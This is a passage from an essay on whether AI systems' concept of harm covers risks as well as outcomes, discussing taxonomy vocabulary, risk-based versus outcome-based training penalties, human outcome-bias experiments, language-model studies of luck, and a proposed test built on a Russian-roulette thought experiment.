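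A probabilistic model doesn't determine which of these concepts a system uses. It supplies the 25/30, the 1/30 and the 4/30, but not the scores of 0, 50 and 100, and it doesn't settle whether a score applies to the result, the probabilities or both. Two systems could assign the same probabilities in Roulette and fill in different rows of the table. If one used outcome harm and the other used change in risk, they might still behave the same way, because both forecasts are 15. Probabilities don't settle the question for people either, since lawyers who work with them every day still argue about whether exposure is an injury.

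### What the training text teaches

If an AI's world model doesn't determine whether its concept of harm moves from outcomes to risks, its training might. Language models learn the word "harm" from text, and people who write about AI don't use it consistently. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) describes research by AIAAIC, which records incidents involving AI and algorithms, into how selected taxonomies use "risk" and "harm". A Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe injures nobody until something else goes wrong. A 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell lists security breaches as a harm, alongside losses of money and reputation. A Google DeepMind paper uses the two words interchangeably. Pownall and Kanayama suspect that some companies prefer to talk about risks because it draws attention away from damage they have already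 done.

The paper gives examples of the confusion but no count, so we can't tell how common it is. Its own definition of risks as "negative impacts that will occur" is also imperfect, because many risks, including the one Shooter imposed, never lead to any impact.

Other writers distinguish harm from risk. *Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of the dangers of speech generators, defines a harm as a negative outcome, a hazard as a source of possible harm, and a risk as the likelihood and severity of harm for someone exposed to a hazard. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, produced a taxonomy for a public database of AI incidents. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), this taxonomy separates harm events from near misses and issues, and counts a tangible harm only if there is observable injury, loss or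 damage.

Even careful vocabularies sometimes use "harm" for things that haven't happened. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes a framework that uses "harm event" for an actual harm and "harm issue" for a reasonable potential harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) defines harm as an outcome, but also describes a taxonomy that records whether each harm is realised or "yet unrealized". Someone who learned the word from such phrases might conclude that an unrealised harm is a kind of harm.

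These documents are a tiny part of a language model's training data, and most of the rest probably treats harm as an outcome, since people ordinarily write about a risk *of* harm. Loose usage in technical writing seems more likely to make a model's concept of harm vaguer than to shift it in a particular direction.

### What the penalties teach

Training by reward and penalty could have a more definite effect. Suppose a machine learns by playing Shooter's game repeatedly, and that every shot is fatal. One version gets a penalty of 100 whenever the gun fires. Another gets a penalty of 16.7, the assessed risk, every time it pulls the trigger. The average penalty is the same, but the version that learns from deaths gets no penalty in five rounds out of six. After ten rounds, there is still a 16 per cent chance that it has never been penalised.

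The gap grows as the danger gets rarer. If *p* is the probability of death, a learner that estimates the average penalty from deaths alone needs about 100 × (1 − *p*)/*p* rounds before its typical error falls to 10 per cent. That is 500 rounds for the revolver and about 100 million for a one-in-a-million risk. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to penalise assessed risk, besides not wanting anyone to die during training.

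The two versions end up equally reluctant to pull the trigger, but they may differ in what they associate with the gun clicking without firing. The version that learned from deaths received no penalty for thousands of clicks, which fits a concept of harm still limited to outcomes. The other version received the same penalty whether the gun clicked or fired, which fits a concept of harm that has moved to risks. A machine that received both kinds of penalty would be closest to counting risks as harms in addition to outcomes.

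Chatbots mostly get penalties based on assessed risk. When someone grades an answer about mixing cleaning products, they seldom find out whether anybody mixed them. They mark the answer down because it might hurt someone. If penalties shape concepts directly, this kind of training should push a model's concept of harm towards risks.

But a penalty can be based on risk without teaching a model that risk is harm. The grader penalized the answer because burns or fumes might follow, and a model trained on many accounts of accidents could learn that reason along with the penalty. Similarly, a learner driver who is scolded for overtaking on a bend when no car was coming doesn't conclude that someone was hurt. De Blanc saw a related difficulty in agents that only maximize a reward signal. They avoid ontological crises because the signal is the same whatever model they use, but for their builders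 the signal is "only a proxy" for changes in the outside world.

Graders also sometimes know how things turned out, for example when they review what an AI agent did in a company's computer system. Knowing the result probably influences how they assess the risk.

### How people judge lucky and unlucky risks

Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), had 566 people read one of two stories. In both, a mother running a bath for her two-year-old son tells him to stand beside it while she answers the phone for five minutes. In one story she returns to find him drowned, and in the other he is standing where she left him. On average, people who read that he drowned put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent, compared with 47 per cent among those who read that he was fine. The first group was also more inclined to say that she should have seen the danger.

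Most people don't endorse this difference when they notice it. When 95 people read both stories, 89 per cent rated the mothers' actions equally wrong and 87 per cent thought the mothers equally blameworthy, but only 64 per cent gave them the same punishment.

Kneer and Izabela Skoczeń then looked for ways to reduce the effect in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten experiments with 2,043 people in total. In the main story, a farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other it floods and kills a worker and his two children. Asking people to estimate the probability before they learned the result made little difference. Telling them that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5 per cent worked best. Among the 169 people who read this version, ratings of the probability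 and of the farmer's negligence no longer differed significantly between the two endings. They still assigned more blame and much more punishment when the river flooded, though the gaps were about half as large as before. More than half of them gave a probability above the expert's 5 per cent.

Graders who see results could therefore pass outcome bias on to an AI system, even if the developer asks them to rate only the risk. A grader who knows that a patient died will tend to rate the advice that patient received as riskier than the same advice given to a patient who recovered. The safest remedy is to hide the result from the grader.

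The findings fit an influential 2008 model by the psychologist Fiery Cushman. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, the model holds that judgements of wrongness depend on what the person believed and wanted, while blame also depends on what happened. Later studies differ slightly on which judgements depend on results. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* compares people who abandon a crime with people who complete it, and found that results affected judgements of wrongness least. The effect on blame fell by half when participants saw both cases, but punishment depended on the result either way. *They should have known better* reports two studies of a driver, the second with 341 people. Most participants gave a heavy punishment only if the driver was negligent and the result was bad, while their views of blame and wrongness depended mostly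 on her negligence. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* found that intention, a bad result and causing that result each increased the punishment people chose.

These results resemble the split concept. People seem to use the risk to judge how wrong an act was and the result to decide how much to punish it. They also condemn acts that turn out well. When the mother's son was unharmed, people still rated her act 5.2 on a seven-point scale of wrongness.

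But all these judgements are about the person who took the risk. None of the experiments asked whether the boy who stayed beside the bath was harmed, or whether the farm workers were harmed in the year when the river stayed low. Someone who thinks the boy lost nothing and someone who thinks he lost a little safety could both give his mother a 5, so the data don't show which view is typical.

The lucky cases also differ in whether anyone could actually have been hurt, which matters for risk-harm. In another of Kneer and Machery's stories, a toymaker uses paint without testing it, though the supplier once had problems with lead. In the lucky version, the paint contains no lead, so the children were in danger only relative to the toymaker's evidence, as with Beth's blank cartridge. The boy beside the bath, by contrast, really could have climbed in. A study of whether risk itself harms people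 would have to separate these two kinds of luck.

### What language models do

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' moral judgements with people's, using stories from 24 cognitive science papers. Newer models agreed with people more often overall, but the models weighted the factors behind the judgements quite differently from people. In the original studies, these factors included whether a harm was avoidable. A model can therefore give the usual human answer for reasons that would lead it to a different answer in an unusual case like Roulette.

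In a 2024 replication of Kneer and Skoczeń's work, cited in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), knowing the outcome shifted language models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than it shifted people's. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now several generations old.

Nakayashiki's experiment tested 11 current models on a related problem. AI agents often write themselves lessons after a task and read them before the next one. In each of 256 invented situations, an agent could use either of two tools. One had worked 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. A scripted run used one of the tools, and the experimenter chose whether it succeeded or failed. The model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then saw the full record of both tools, the latest result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

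When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when they read an irrelevant note instead. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never switched to the worse tool after such a failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 39 per cent of cases. Part of the shift may be reasonable, because a recent failure can be a sign that a tool has broken. The effect was about a quarter as large when the record stated that failures were independent.

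The opposite kind of luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to succeed, models chose it again in 0.4 per cent of cases, against 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note. This case is the closer parallel to Roulette, where a bad gamble turns out well, so the result is mildly reassuring. But every model could see how unreliable the worse tool was. An agent without that information that had pulled the trigger five times and heard five clicks would have much less reason to stop. The study also covers only which tool models use next, not whether anyone suffered a harm.

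Two other studies are related but don't test this directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked models to assign blame and punishment in stories about drunk driving, medical errors and workplace safety lapses, to see whether anger made them harsher. The negligence leads to harm in every story, so the answers don't show whether the models were judging the risk or the result. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, personal disputes from an online forum where people ask who was in the wrong, and varied both how each dispute was told and the format of the question. A test of whether models believe in risk-harm would need the same variation, because a model whose verdicts depend on wording or format could seem to hold that belief in one version of a question and not in another.

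### A test that would separate the four concepts

None of these studies tests whether a language model would say that a person who escaped a risk was harmed. A direct test would vary the probability and the result of the same act. Shooter plays her game on Target with a one in six, one in 600, or one in 600,000 chance of firing, and Target is either unhurt or wounded. An expert states the probability, as in Kneer and Skoczeń's most successful version, and the model has to repeat it so that the experimenter can check that the result hasn't changed the model's estimate. A fresh session then rates, from 0 to 100, how much the game harmed Target, and another rates how strong a complaint she has against Shooter.

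The four concepts predict different patterns as the probability rises.

| Concept | Harm rating if Target is unhurt | Harm rating if Target is wounded | Rating of her complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stays on outcomes | Stays at 0 | Same at every probability | Follows the injury |
| The system adds risk-harm | Rises | Higher than if unhurt, and may rise | Rises |
| Change in risk replaces harm | Rises | Rises, and equals the rating if unhurt | Rises |
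| The concept splits in two | Stays at 0 | Same at every probability | Rises, even if she is unhurt |

Finkelstein holds that an injury absorbs the harm of having been put at risk. If so, the rating for the wounded Target would stay level, which makes the ratings for the unhurt Target more informative.

The experimenter would need to word each question in several ways, in case the answers depend on the format. Language models were also probably trained on philosophical discussions of Russian roulette, and might repeat a published argument instead of applying their own concept. Less familiar cases would help, such as the untested paint, with one version where the paint was always safe and another where some tins contained lead but no child happened to get one. It would also help to test what models do as well as how they answer. For example, an agent that keeps a safety log for a fleet of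 delivery robots could have to decide whether to record each near miss under "harm" or "risk", and how much compensation to offer each person involved.

Asking successive models the same questions would show whether the concept is moving, but not why, because each new model differs from the last in its training text, its penalties and much else. To isolate the effect of the penalties, researchers could train two copies of one model on many rounds of simulated Russian roulette in which the gun is aimed at a sleeping person. One copy would get a penalty only when the gun fired, and the other would get a smaller penalty at every pull of the trigger. Once both had learned not to pull the trigger, the researchers could ask each copy whether the game had harmed a sleeper who woke up unhurt. If the copy penalized at every pull output yes more often, the kind of penalty would be the likely reason.
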